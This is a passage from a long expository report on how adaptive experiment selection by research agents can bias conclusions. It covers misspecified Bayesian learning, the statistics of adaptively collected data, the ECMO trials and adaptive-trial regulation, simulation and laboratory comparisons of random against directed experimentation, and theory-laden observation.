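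A patient seller never charges the middle price. Whenever she is undecided, she expects to gain a lot from learning which hypothesis is right, so she experiments with the high or low price. The results weaken her belief in whichever hypothesis she was starting to accept, so her beliefs and prices oscillate forever. She keeps experimenting, unlike a learner with correct hypotheses, who eventually has nothing left worth testing.

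The patient seller also earns less, averaging −1.3 while the impatient seller averages −0.3, the best payoff available. The impatient seller gets there by luck, having settled on the middle price because she couldn't tell two false hypotheses apart.

### Would the agent notice?

At the middle price, H and L both predict an average of 0, but the seller averages −0.3. This shortfall counts equally against both, so she will never find the error by comparing H with L. She could find it by comparing either one with the data, since if σ = 1, the average shortfall is three standard errors from zero after 100 units of time. The same check would expose the patient seller's error, because she always expects at least −1 from the price she chooses and averages −1.3.

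Fudenberg and colleagues give two replies to the objection that a seller would notice a problem and rethink her model. First, every sequence of results has some chance of occurring under her hypotheses, so even endless cycling doesn't strictly contradict them, and a Bayesian need not reject them. Second, readers can take the analysis as a prediction of what happens before a less strictly Bayesian agent tests its model and abandons it.

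The first reply is correct about Bayesian updating, but it also shows that updating gives little protection. Liang describes an agent that considers only two probabilities for a result, q and 1 − q, and then sees that result every time. If q is 0.6 and the agent starts undecided, after 50 such results it favours 0.6 over 0.4 by more than 600 million to one. Yet the favoured hypothesis gives that run a probability of about 8 in a trillion. As the run continues, the agent grows more certain of this hypothesis even though the results fit it less and less well. The second reply seems more useful for research agents because it leaves open when the test comes.

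### Which errors can last

Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021), in *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning*, allow many more hypotheses and any finite number of actions and outcomes. They prove that if an agent settles on one action, however patient the agent is, that action must be a demanding kind of Berk–Nash equilibrium they call uniform. When several hypotheses fit the resulting data equally well, the action must be a best choice under each of them. If some of these hypotheses differ only about untried actions, the action need only be a best choice under some belief over that group.

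The stricter condition is needed because chance keeps moving the agent's belief among hypotheses that fit the data equally well. In one example, a seller can charge any whole number from 3 to 7, and customers' valuations are spread evenly between 3 and 7. She believes they are spread evenly over either 0 to 8 or 2 to 10. At a price of 5, half of the customers buy, while her hypotheses predict 3/8 and 5/8, so both are equally far off. But 5 is the best price only under the higher range. Sooner or later a run of few buyers makes her confident in the lower range and she cuts the price, so her price never settles.

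Suppose an action is the single best choice whichever of the best-fitting hypotheses the agent believes. An agent whose beliefs start close enough to those hypotheses will then very probably settle on that action, even if it is a bad one.

Their clearest example of a lasting error is a worker who chooses an effort level of 0, 1 or 2. The true chances of success are 1/12, 1/2 and 9/10, and the payoff is effort × success − effort/2, where success is 1 and failure is 0. The average payoff is therefore 0.8 for effort 2 and 0 for the other two levels. But the worker underestimates how much effort matters. He believes the chances are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, plus an unknown skill term between −1/4 and 1/4.

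If he makes no effort, he succeeds one time in twelve, which is exactly what his model predicts for a skill of −1/4. He then calculates that high effort would succeed only 5/12 of the time, for an average payoff of −1/6, so he continues to make no effort. Being more patient wouldn't change his choice, because in his model every level of effort reveals skill, and he thinks he has already measured his. High effort is also a stable outcome. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that he has some chance of ending up at either one, whatever his initial belief, provided it rules out none of the skill levels in his model.

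In bandit problems, where the agent thinks each action reveals nothing about the others, a correctly specified agent's chance of getting stuck on the wrong action shrinks to zero as it becomes more patient. Here too, a misspecified agent can permanently abandon the best action, however patient it is. This happens if, under one of the hypotheses that best fit the action's results, its expected payoff is lower than some alternative's is under every hypothesis the agent considers.

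### What carries over to research agents

These agents start with a fixed set of hypotheses, update by Bayes' rule and never check whether any hypothesis fits. The 2021 paper by Fudenberg and colleagues cites other theoretical work on agents that change or expand their set of models. A real research agent can compare its predictions with its results, and a language model can propose a curve that nobody included at the start. The theorems therefore identify errors that would persist if a research agent never used these abilities, but they do not show that it must stay wrong. Experiments are needed to measure how often language-model agents use these abilities.

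The theorems also describe long-run behavior, and laboratory campaigns are short. GPT-5 had six rounds in the protein project, far too few for the theorems to predict its conclusions. But a short campaign also gives an agent less time to discover that its model is wrong, and its final belief may enter the scientific record before any cycle becomes visible.

Testing whether their hypotheses fit their data would help some of these agents much more than others. The seller at the middle price would quickly notice a problem, because her payoffs are lower than both of her hypotheses predict. The test would not help the worker who makes no effort, because his model predicts his results exactly. The parabola agent has the same problem, with three correct predictions around x = 3 and no data near x = 8. Either of them could think of the true hypothesis and still have no data that favour it over the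 old one. To get such data, the worker would have to try high effort, which is a waste according to his current model.

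## Adaptive clinical trials and the statistics of adaptively collected data

The worker who never tried hard had a false model, but an agent can get a plain average wrong without using any model. This can happen even when every measurement is accurate, because early results decide how many measurements each candidate receives. Medical statisticians know this problem well from adaptive designs, and drug regulators have written rules for such designs.

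### Averages that come out too low

Suppose that a reaction works half the time. An agent tries it once and repeats it only if the first trial succeeds.

| Campaign | Probability | Trials | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Success, then failure | 1/4 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Success, then success | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The average of the campaigns' success rates is ½ × 0 + ¼ × 0.5 + ¼ × 1 = 0.375, well below the true rate of 0.5. But four typical campaigns contain six trials and three successes, so pooling all the trials gives 0.5.

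A campaign that starts with a failure keeps a success rate of 0, while one that starts with a success gets a second trial, which on average lowers its rate. Pooling removes the bias because it counts every trial equally. However, it requires the records of all the campaigns, including those that ended after one failure. The campaigns must also concern the same reaction, so an agent that runs one campaign on each of a hundred different reactions cannot pool them.

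Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that many acquisition rules bias sample averages downward. In their setup, a rule picks one of several options to sample in each of a fixed number of rounds. The proof needs two conditions. First, if the rule would pick an option, it must still pick it if that option's average so far were higher and everything else were the same. Second, when the rule passes over an option, that option's results must not affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, an option's average falls below its true mean in expectation whenever the number of times the rule samples the option depends on the option's own results.

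These conditions hold for the greedy rule, which always samples the current leader, and for a common upper-confidence-bound rule. The smallest example in the paper has two options with success rates μ₁ and μ₂. Each gets one trial, and a third trial goes to the leader, or to the first option if they tie. The bias for the first option is

−½ μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂

With μ₁ = 0.5 and μ₂ = 1, this is −0.125, which gives the 0.375 above.

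The size of the bias depends on the rule. In simulations by Nie and colleagues, the estimate for the best option soon became almost unbiased under the upper-confidence-bound rule, because the rule kept sampling that option. This did not happen under the greedy rule, which could abandon the best option for good after a few bad early results. Under both rules, the poorer options could stay underestimated for a long time. *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) also found a downward bias for every option in 10,000 simulated runs of 200 samples each. Someone who uses an agent's data to judge its rejected candidates will therefore tend to underrate them.

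### Winners that come out too high

People who read only about the winning option face the opposite bias, because its average tends to be too high. In the three-trial example, where both options work half the time, each option's average is 0.4375 in expectation, slightly below the true rate of 0.5. But if the agent reports only the higher of the two averages, the reported average is 0.6875 in expectation. Nie and colleagues distinguish this "winner's curse" from their own result because it comes from selective reporting and would occur even if the agent had collected its data at random.

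Measuring the winning option again removes the winner's curse, as long as the agent reports the new results whatever they are and leaves out the data it used to pick that option. The Ginkgo staff did something close to this when they retested GPT-5's top recipes.

An agent can also inflate a result by repeating only failed experiments. If it tries the reaction once and repeats it only after a failure, the success rate it reports averages 0.625 across campaigns. This can look like good practice, because an agent follows the same rule when it reruns a disappointing experiment in case the robot made a mistake but accepts a success at once.

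### Looking repeatedly and stopping early

Optional stopping means deciding whether to collect more data after seeing the results so far. Suppose there is no real effect and an agent uses a test with a 5% false positive rate. If it tests once, at the end, it will wrongly announce an effect one time in 20. If it tests after each of five equal batches and stops at the first significant result, it will do so about 14% of the time. Five separate experiments would give 23%, but these looks share data, so their errors overlap. Ten looks give about 19%, and an agent that can continue forever is certain to find a "significant" effect eventually. (These figures assume normally distributed measurements.)

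The usual correction is a stricter threshold. With five equally spaced looks, a p-value threshold of about 1.6% at each one keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. The statistician has to know how many looks there could have been, including any that didn't happen because the trial stopped early.

### The dispute over stopping rules

Some statisticians deny that the stopping rule should matter. Suppose an agent reports nine successes and three failures in a test of whether the success rate is above one half. If the agent had planned 12 trials, the one-sided p-value is 7.3%. If it had planned to continue until the third failure, the p-value is 3.3%. The data are the same in both cases, but the p-values differ because each includes the probability of results that did not occur, and the two plans allow different possible results.

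The likelihood principle holds that all the evidence a dataset provides about an unknown θ is in the likelihood, the probability of the data under each value of θ. In both cases the likelihood is proportional to θ⁹(1 − θ)³, so the principle implies that the evidence is the same. The earlier argument that an agent with a correct model can ignore how it selected its data also relies on canceling factors that don't depend on θ. That argument is compatible with the biased averages, because the likelihood describes what one dataset implies about θ, while bias is calculated by averaging over all the datasets the agent might have collected.

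Frequentists reply that a method should rarely mislead the people who use it. If an agent keeps collecting data until its 95% interval excludes zero, the interval will always exclude zero eventually, even if the true effect is zero. Bayesian updating with a flat prior doesn't prevent this, because for normal data with known noise, the Bayesian interval is the same as the frequentist one.

Bayesians can answer that a flat prior gives no weight to the possibility that the effect is exactly zero. Suppose an agent instead compares a precise null hypothesis with a rival it fixed in advance. If the null is true, the chance that the data will ever favour the rival by 20 to 1 is at most 1 in 20, however often the agent looks. This guarantee should satisfy a frequentist too, though the agent will often need more data than for a single 5% test.

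When a research agent chooses its own data, the likelihood view requires a correct model, a complete record of the data that influenced the agent's choices, and a prior that nobody adjusted after seeing the results. The frequentist view requires the agent's rule for choosing data, including what it would have done if the results had been different. An agent that picks experiments by unwritten reasoning may be able to provide the complete record, but it has no written rule to consult for what it would have done with different results.

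### Weighting by the chance of selection

If someone does know the selection probabilities, inverse-probability weighting can remove the bias from an average. Let sₜ be the option that the agent samples in round t, yₜ the result, and qₜ(k) the probability, given everything so far, that it would pick option k. Over T rounds, the estimate of option k's mean is

μ̂ₖ = (1/T) Σₜ 1[sₜ = k] yₜ / qₜ(k)

where 1[sₜ = k] is 1 if the agent picked option k and 0 otherwise. A result that had a one-in-ten chance of entering the data counts ten times, standing in for the nine occasions on which the agent would have skipped it. An auditor can use the same idea on documents that a search agent selected.

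This correction also requires overlap, so it cannot help the agent that never repeats a failure. Suppose instead that the agent repeats a failure 10% of the time. The weighted estimate now averages 0.5 over many campaigns, which is the correct value. But in one campaign in 40, the agent fails, repeats the experiment, and succeeds. The estimate is then ½ × (0 + 1/0.1) = 5, a success rate of 500%.

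The variance of a single round's term is E[y²]/q − μ², which grows without limit as q shrinks. In this example, the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.83, compared with 0.35 for an agent that always runs two trials. If the agent repeats failures only 1% of the time, the standard deviation rises to 2.5, and one campaign in 400 produces an estimated success rate of 5,000%. Analysts often cap the largest weights, which reduces the variance but brings back some of the bias.

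### The ECMO trial in newborns

A small trial at the University of Michigan shows how adaptive allocation can leave a comparison with almost no data on one side. Extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO) pumps a patient's blood through a machine that adds oxygen, which lets the lungs rest. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, tested it on newborns whose risk of dying they estimated at 80% or more. They believed ECMO saved lives and did not want to withhold it from half the infants, but they felt compelled to run a randomised study.

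Their compromise was a "randomised play-the-winner" rule, which worked like an urn that started with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment. For each infant, the statisticians drew a ball to choose the treatment and put it back. They added an ECMO ball if the infant survived on ECMO or died on conventional treatment, and a conventional ball otherwise. Randomisation would stop once they had added ten balls of one kind.

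The first infant received ECMO and survived. The second had a 1/3 chance of being assigned to conventional treatment, was assigned to it, and died. The odds of assignment to ECMO then rose to 3 to 1, and they rose further with each survivor. The next eight infants all received ECMO and survived, as did two more after randomisation ended. In total, all 11 infants on ECMO survived, and the one infant on conventional treatment died.

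Given that every ECMO patient survived, the urn had a 3/11 (27%) chance of assigning no more controls after the second infant, so such a lopsided result was not surprising. Bartlett and colleagues wrote that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. Three pairs would have reduced that chance to about 8%.

They nevertheless concluded that the study proved ECMO's benefit. The trial's own comparison is less conclusive. Suppose treatment made no difference, so the second infant would have died and the other nine randomised infants would have lived either way. The probability that the urn would assign the second infant to conventional treatment and the other nine to ECMO is then 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/11 = 1/22, or 4.5%. A standard exact test, which treats the group sizes of nine and one as fixed, gives 10%. So even frequentists can disagree about whether the result is significant at the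 5% level.

Bartlett and colleagues relied heavily on outside evidence that conventional treatment usually failed. Before their unit adopted ECMO, more than 90% of such infants had died there. In the months after the trial, eight more infants received ECMO and lived, while two did not receive it and died. But critics pointed out that the single control had been the sickest infant in the study, as Ware (1989) reports in *Investigating Therapies of Potentially Great Benefit*. Another hospital had reported that all 15 of its infants with a similar condition survived on modified conventional ventilation.

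Ware and his medical colleagues therefore ran a second trial at two Harvard hospitals, where 11 of 13 comparable infants had died in 1982 and 1983. They randomised infants in balanced blocks until one group had four deaths, then gave ECMO to every infant after that. In the randomised phase, all nine infants on ECMO survived, as did six of the ten on conventional treatment. Of the next 20 infants, 19 survived.

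The second trial supported ECMO, but it also suggested that conventional treatment worked much better than the hospitals' past records implied. The numbers are small, and care may have improved since 1983. The Michigan trial could not have revealed such a change because it had only one control patient. An agent that quickly abandons a method with a poor reputation also collects too little data to tell whether the reputation is deserved. It usually lacks the ethical reason for stopping early, since testing a poor chemical mixture, for example, doesn't harm a patient.

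The stopping-rule dispute also had practical consequences in the Harvard analysis. The team stopped before a fourth death on ECMO, so Ware could state only that the p-value was below 5%. He then calculated an interval from the likelihood, which he considered valid despite the early stop, and concluded with 95% confidence that ECMO raised survival by at least 13 percentage points. That calculation relied on large-sample theory, which is questionable with only ten controls.

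### What regulators ask for

The main international guideline on adaptive trials is E20, from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards. The draft, ICH's *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), was endorsed on 25 June 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued the same text for comment that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), labelled "Not for implementation". E20 was not among the guidelines that ICH adopted or reported progress on in June 2026, according to *ICH adopts GCP Annex 2, announces progress on other guidelines* (Eglovitch, 2026). ICH scheduled its next assembly for 17 and 18 November. Until the FDA adopts a final version, its November 2019 guidance still applies to American trials.

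E20 applies to confirmatory trials, which are meant to establish that a treatment works. The European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E20 adaptive designs for clinical trials* says the guideline covers trials that allow "pre-specified modifications" based on an interim analysis. A company may drop a dose or enlarge a trial partway through, but it must write down beforehand how the results will determine that change. Pharmaphorum's *On the ICH E20 draft guideline (2025) for adaptive clinical trials* explains that the draft also covers control of false positives and appropriate estimates of the treatment effect. The draft discusses Bayesian methods too, so a company can comply without settling the dispute over stopping rules.

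Regulators also limit who learns about interim results, because doctors who can guess which treatment is doing better may enrol or assess patients differently. GMP News' *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials* summarises the existing American advice to keep even the changes to a trial hidden from investigators and participants as far as possible. If an interim analysis leads to a larger trial, for instance, hospitals might hear only that recruitment has not reached its target. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* that drug companies broadly support the E20 draft, but some object to having to justify an adaptive design more fully than a conventional one.

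### Which requirements a research agent could meet

A language model that chooses experiments by its own reasoning does not meet the first requirement, because nobody can read its rule beforehand. Its operators could partly meet the requirement by freezing the model version, prompt, tools and sampling settings before the campaign, which would fix the rule but not make it readable. The agent could also preregister a written plan, but only checking the log would show whether it followed the plan.

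Freezing the agent would let the operators measure its false positive rate. They could run it on simulated experiments with no real effect and count how often it reports one. If the true rate is 5%, 400 simulated campaigns would estimate it with a standard error of about one percentage point. The estimate would apply to the laboratory only if the simulated data resembled real data and the agent behaved the same way in the simulations as in the laboratory.

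They could estimate selection probabilities similarly, by returning the agent to an earlier point in its log and asking it many times for the next experiment. This works poorly for unlikely choices, which matter most for weighting. An experiment with a 1% chance would appear about ten times in 1,000 reruns, so its weight would be uncertain by roughly 30%. It would be simpler to have a random number generator pick a fixed share of the experiments, using known probabilities.

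Limits on who sees interim results cannot apply to the agent in a closed loop, but its operators can keep that knowledge out of other decisions. In the Michigan trial, the statistician who updated the urn knew the treatments only as A and B. A laboratory could likewise use a separate program, with no access to the agent's hypothesis, to decide which measurements are faulty.

The easiest way to meet all three requirements is to let the agent explore freely and then test its main conclusion in a new experiment. The operators would fix the sample size, analysis and threshold beforehand, randomise the order of the samples, and hide their identities from whoever scores them. The unwritten rule would still determine which conclusion gets tested, but it would not influence the data in the test.

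## Simulations and laboratory tests of random against chosen experiments

Testing a conclusion in a new experiment does not help an agent decide how to explore before reaching that conclusion. Several groups have compared exploration strategies, mostly in simulations, where they know the truth and can score each strategy against it. Random choice did best in some of these comparisons, but in one it needed ten times as many experiments as directed choice.

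### Simulated scientists

*Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, by Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman, makes the broadest case for random choice. It was released as a preprint in 2022, and a revised version appeared in the journal *Collective Intelligence* in February 2026. The preprint's simulated world consists of points in 20 or 100 dimensions. Each dimension stands for a measurable property, such as the height or brain size of an imaginary species. The points form 2, 10 or 30 clusters, and within a cluster some properties rise and fall together. To run an experiment, a simulated scientist fixes one property at a chosen value, and the simulation draws the other properties from the points that have that value.

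Each scientist's theory is an autoencoder, a neural network that passes an observation through a middle layer of only three or six units and then reconstructs it. Because the layer is so small, the network has to find regularities. The network's error is the gap between the observation and the reconstruction. Groups of five or ten scientists collected 300 observations between them. In some runs they pooled all their data, and in others they averaged their networks, swapped parts of them, or taught each other with made-up examples.

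The table gives each strategy's average error compared with random choice, over 9,060 simulations. Negative numbers are better.

| Strategy | Where the next experiment goes | Error on the group's own data | Error on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Near an observation the theory explains well | −433 | +1,228 |
| Disagreement | Near one on which two scientists' theories differ | −405 | +667 |
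| Falsification | Near one the theory explains badly | −276 | +657 |
| Novelty | Far from all earlier observations | +158 | +262 |

The three strategies that used a theory scored better than random choice on the data the scientists had collected, but worse against the ground truth. Two mixtures of these strategies followed the same pattern. The pattern appeared even though the directed scientists each began with ten random observations and continued to choose at random 10% of the time. The scores are in units of reconstruction error, so they can be used to rank the strategies but not to calculate percentage differences between them.

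The scientists could see only their error on their own data. Among groups with the same strategy, those that fitted their own data better also tended to fit the truth better. This error was misleading only for choosing between strategies. A community that switched to whichever strategy seemed to be working would have drifted towards confirmation, the worst strategy.

Dubova and colleagues attribute the result to the kind of data each group collected. Groups that used a theory gathered less varied observations, which were easier to fit. The novelty seekers gathered varied but unusual ones. Random choice produced observations that were fairly varied and fairly representative. They measure representativeness as the average probability of the observations under the truth, and the confirming groups scored highest on it. But observations taken only from the centre of the densest cluster would also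 score highly, so a lack of variety is the likelier cause of those groups' poor theories.

They also checked whether directed choice had been at an unfair disadvantage. In case the scientists needed a decent theory before they could use it to choose experiments, each was first trained on up to 100 random observations, but this did not change the ranking. Novelty seeking did not win even when data were very scarce, and random choice was measurably ahead once a group had 40 to 60 observations.

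### What the simulation builds in

Random choice has an advantage in this model that it would often lack in a laboratory. When a scientist picks one property and value at random, the simulation fills in the other 19 or 99 properties from the truth. The final test also draws its cases from the truth, so random data are close to a sample from the target distribution.

The same feature makes the space easy to search. The simulated scientist has to set only one of the 100 dimensions, and the simulation supplies only combinations that occur, so every observation belongs to one of the clusters. A chemist who picks the concentrations of 20 ingredients at random has no such help, and may find that most of the mixtures do nothing.

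The theorists are also very simple. A network with six middle units cannot fully describe 30 clusters, so their models are misspecified, which is the condition under which active learning bias appears. The falsifiers are weaker than their name suggests because they experiment near past failures, where the data may just be noisy, instead of looking for the untested prediction most likely to fail. A parabola agent that followed this rule would have little reason to move from its data below x = 5 to the second peak at x = 8.

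All experiments in the model require the same time and effort. Dubova and colleagues acknowledge that theory-motivated experiments might be easier or faster in practice, and they do not advise individual scientists to avoid them. In the Santa Fe Institute's *Reassessing the scientific method* (2026), Dubova repeats that it is too early to give up carefully designed experiments.

A more basic objection is that random sampling requires first deciding what to sample from. Jessica, in the blog post *How much should theories guide learning through experiments?*, points out that this decision involves a theory about what matters. Dubova replied under the post that perfectly theory-neutral experiments are probably unachievable, but asked whether perfect falsification is any more achievable. She also wrote that all three authors had expected falsification and crucial experiments to perform best.

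Another commenter gave an example from economics. Researchers disagreed about whether people's choices in games match the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by deviating alone. Supporters tested the prediction on games where it worked, and skeptics tested it on games where it failed. The proposed remedy was to test it on randomly selected games. Someone still has to define the pool of games, but neither side can then pick favorable games from it.

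Dubova and colleagues also scored every scientist on the whole space, which is unfair to specialists. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, scored simulated scientists only on the region that their own community studied. Over 2,301 simulations, the scientists still overrated their theories. As the simulated world became more complex, the gap between perceived and actual success grew, because perceived success stayed level while actual success fell. This trend is more informative than the size of the gap, which means little because the paper reports perceived success as an absolute error and actual success as a percentage error. The study varied how scientists copy each other, so it shows that specialists can have the same illusion, but not that they would do better by choosing experiments at random.

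### Other strategies, tested on models of human behaviour

Musslick, Hewson and colleagues (2023), in *An Evaluation of Experimental Sampling Strategies for Autonomous Empirical Research*, repeated the comparison with a different kind of truth and theory. As the truth, they used four published models of human behaviour, which covered sorting objects into categories, choosing between gambles, naming the ink colour of a colour word (the Stroop task), and switching between tasks. The simulated theorist fitted a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum of factors into a probability. The theorist started with ten evenly spaced conditions and chose ten more in each of 50 rounds.

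Their falsifier could search the whole space. It trained a neural network to predict where the current theory would have the largest error, then ran its next experiments there. Compared with random choice, its error was only about 2% lower on gambles, and it was higher on the other three tasks, by 4% for the Stroop task, 23% for task switching and 25% for categorisation.

A second strategy compared two regressions, one with interactions between factors and one without, and chose the experiments for which their predictions differed most. It did worse than random choice on all four tasks, by 1% to 39%. A third strategy chose the conditions whose outcomes were most uncertain under the theory. It did worse than random choice on the Stroop task and about the same on the other three. Novelty seeking never differed clearly from random choice.

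Musslick and colleagues attribute these losses to narrow sampling. They cite a correlation of 0.51 between a run's final error and the variance of its observations, but this means that more varied observations went with larger errors, the opposite of what narrow sampling would predict. The correlation also pools the four tasks, and the tasks with the most varied observations happened to have the largest errors under random choice, so it is poor evidence for either view. The gamble task counts against their explanation, because the winning falsifier's observations there had a variance of about 0.03, compared with 0.20 for random choice. Narrow sampling is therefore not always harmful, though it may still explain the other losses.

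### Random reactions in a chemistry laboratory

*Anthropogenic biases in chemical reaction data hinder exploratory inorganic synthesis* (Jia, Lynch and colleagues, 2019), a study by a group at Haverford College in Pennsylvania, compared random experiments with ones that chemists had chosen. The group studied metal oxides that form crystals around amines, a large family of nitrogen compounds. A public database held 5,010 such structures made with 415 amines, and the most popular 17% of the amines appeared in 79% of the structures. According to the group's notebooks, its own students had also worked almost entirely at pH 8, the value in the first published recipe, in 557 reactions over three years.

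Such habits would make sense if the popular choices worked better. To test this, the group took 27 popular amines and 28 that were unpopular or absent from the database, planned ten reactions for each with random pH and quantities, and carried out 548 reactions. At least one good crystal formed for 17 of the popular amines (63%) and 21 of the others (75%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The popular amines were not significantly cheaper either. Reactions also succeeded over a wide range of pH.

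The group then trained some machine learning models on 467 reactions that people had chosen, and others on 370 random reactions. Both sets of reactions covered the same 37 amines, so they differed only in the reaction conditions. The group tested the models on 110 new reactions with 11 amines that neither set contained. The best model trained on human choices was right 69% of the time, and the best one trained on random reactions was right 79% of the time. Since 69 of the 110 reactions failed, a model that always predicted failure would have been right 63% of the time. The gap was larger for successful reactions, of which the model trained on human choices identified 46% and the model trained on random reactions identified 85%.

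The test reactions were also random, though, which favours the model trained on random reactions. A test using the conditions chemists usually choose might have narrowed or reversed the gap. The group's further experiments hint at this. For two amines, each model predicted successes that the other did not. When the chemists tried ten of each model's predictions per amine, 16 of 20 worked for the model trained on human choices and 12 of 20 for the other. But for six more amines, only the model trained on random reactions predicted successes that the other did not, and at least one of these predictions worked for every amine.

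The random reactions also drew on human knowledge, because Jia and colleagues sampled most heavily around the published recipe and excluded conditions that made no physical sense. Their result therefore supports random choice within limits set by chemists. They compared random choice only with human habit, not with an algorithm.

About a year later, two of the senior authors, Schrier and Norquist, wrote in *Rolling the dice again* that random reactions may not be the best way to build a dataset, but are better than relying on humans. In their experiments on chemical systems new to them, they had first looked for the working limits of each variable and left optimisation for later. They had also built a robotic system, RAPID, which runs enough reactions on one family of crystals that the choice of reactions matters less, and software, ESCALATE, which records experiments in more detail than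 a notebook.

### Where directed choice won

The Toronto mass-spectrometry agent is a recent example of chosen experiments outperforming random ones. In the replay by Liu and colleagues, it typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. At 15 minutes per injection, this would save nearly two hours. When limited to four injections, the agent found the best well in two of three campaigns, while random choice would find it 14% of the time.

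The plate had an obvious structure, with six oxidant systems at four concentrations each, plus four controls. The winner was potassium permanganate at its highest concentration, and the best well of any other oxidant gave only about 8% as much product. A fixed schedule that tried every oxidant at its highest concentration first would have reached the winner within six injections, and in 3.5 on average if it took the oxidants in random order. This suggests that the structure of the plate, more than the agent's judgement, accounts for much of the gain over random order, although that schedule is easy to pick in hindsight and the highest concentration is not always the best. The evidence also comes from only 23 campaigns with one model, Claude Opus 5.

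Éltető, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, report a larger gain on a harder problem. Their system at Google DeepMind tries to work out how a simulated learner makes decisions. The learner repeatedly chooses between options that may give a reward, and each experiment is a schedule that sets which options give a reward on each trial. ATLAS trains many small neural networks on the data so far, with different penalties for complexity, and keeps a varied set of those that predict well. It then searches for the schedule on which their predictions differ most, runs it, and trains new networks from scratch.

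The test was whether the final model had the same internal structure as the learner, with the same variables influencing each other. After 100 experiments, ATLAS had recovered the right structure in all eight runs for each of two types of learner. Random schedules needed 1,000 experiments to do this. Schedules of a kind psychologists commonly use also needed 1,000 for the first learner, and for the second they never recovered the structure in all eight runs. The gain was smaller by other measures. For example, 100 ATLAS experiments revealed the first learner's internal states about as well as 500 random ones.

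ATLAS relies on disagreement between models, the same idea that lost on all four tasks for Musslick and colleagues, plausibly because their two regressions had fixed forms and were both wrong. Like the seller with two false hypotheses, such an agent can keep running experiments that separate its hypotheses without getting closer to the truth. ATLAS builds new hypotheses in every round, and its networks could represent both learners. Éltető and colleagues knew in advance that the networks could do this, because earlier work had tested this type of network on the same two learners. They have not yet tried ATLAS on real subjects, whose decision rules may not fit any of its networks. The two studies also differ in their tasks and in how they score a theory, so comparing them does not isolate the reason for their different results.

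The final models in ATLAS were the same type of network as the ones that chose the data. Data chosen for one model can be less useful to another. *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning* (Lowell, Lipton and Wallace, 2019) tested this by letting one model select text examples for people to label, then training a different model on those examples. The second model did not consistently do better than it would have with randomly selected examples. This matters for shared datasets because later researchers will probably use different models from the agent that collected the data.

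### Does the goal explain the difference?

These results may differ because the agents had different goals. Lopsided data do little harm to a search for the best item but can distort a general theory. That would explain why directed choice did better on the Toronto plate and random choice did better in the simulations by Dubova and colleagues.

The Toronto replay partly tests this account, because one agent pursued both goals on the same plate and needed more injections to recover the full ranking than to find the best well. The test is weak, partly because Liu and colleagues did not calculate how often random choice would recover the ranking, so it is unclear whether the agent's advantage over random choice was smaller for the ranking than for the best well. Three of the six systems were also too close to rank reliably, given the measurement error of about 13%. The replay returned the same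 stored measurement every time, so the agent may have been reproducing an order that was partly noise.

Other results do not fit this distinction. ATLAS was learning a theory, and directed choice beat random choice by a wide margin. The parabola agent was looking for an optimum and missed it because it stayed near the peak it had already found. If a quarter of all settings give a y above 60, six random measurements would have an 82% chance (1 − 0.75⁶) of including at least one of them. The Haverford results also blur the distinction, since the model trained on broad, random data was better at finding new crystals.

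The agent's hypotheses may matter as much as its goal. Directed choice did well on the Toronto plate, where the obvious hypothesis (that some oxidants work much better than others) was true, and in ATLAS, where the hypotheses could match the learner. It did badly when the theories were too simple for the world. This second explanation is also a conjecture, and it has a minor exception in the gambles, where the falsifier won by a small margin even though a logistic regression cannot fully capture how people distort probabilities.

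None of these studies varied the goal and the quality of the hypotheses separately, but a simulation could easily do so. It would put random and directed agents in the same world, give half of each group theories that can represent it and the other half theories that cannot, and score every agent on the best item it found and on its predictions across the whole space. If the goal explains the results, directed agents should predict worse than random agents even when their theories can represent the world. If the quality of the hypotheses explains the results, directed agents with theories that can represent the world should score higher than random agents on both measures.

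## The history of observation guided by theory

Philosophers of science have argued for more than a century that observation depends on theory. If they are right, scientists faced this problem long before AI research agents existed. Historical cases lack the controls of a simulation, but they show how long particular errors lasted and what ended them.

### Where scientists look, what they accept and what they see

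The physicist Pierre Duhem made an early version of the argument in 1906. Anyone who reads a voltage from a dial relies on a theory of how the meter works, so a surprising reading may mean that either the hypothesis or the theory of the meter is wrong. In 1958 Norwood Russell Hanson called seeing itself "theory laden", and Thomas Kuhn took up the idea in 1962. *Terminal obsession* points out that their versions differ widely. A theory can affect where scientists look, which readings they accept, and what they see.

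Kuhn used an imagined experiment, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), to illustrate how theory affects where scientists look. Galileo and a follower of Aristotle study a stone swinging on a string. The Aristotelian thinks of it as a falling stone that the string holds back, so he records its weight, its starting height and the time it takes to come to rest. Galileo thinks of it as moving along part of a circle, so he records the radius, the angle and the time per swing. Both records could be accurate, but neither would contain the data needed to test the other theory.

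Expectations can also change what people see. In a psychology experiment, people who glimpsed a black four of hearts reported an ordinary red one. In 1875 the physicist Arthur Worthington began lighting the splashes of falling drops with a flash and drawing them from memory. He drew them as symmetrical, but when he switched to photography in 1894, the photographs showed that they were irregular. He then found irregular splashes in some of his old drawings too, which he had dismissed as accidents.

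Simple readings are harder for a theory to distort. Joseph Priestley and Antoine Lavoisier disagreed about what happens when things burn, but when they ran the same test on a gas, they reported the same water levels. Most research agents read numbers from instruments, so their hypotheses are more likely to affect where they look and which readings they accept than the readings themselves.

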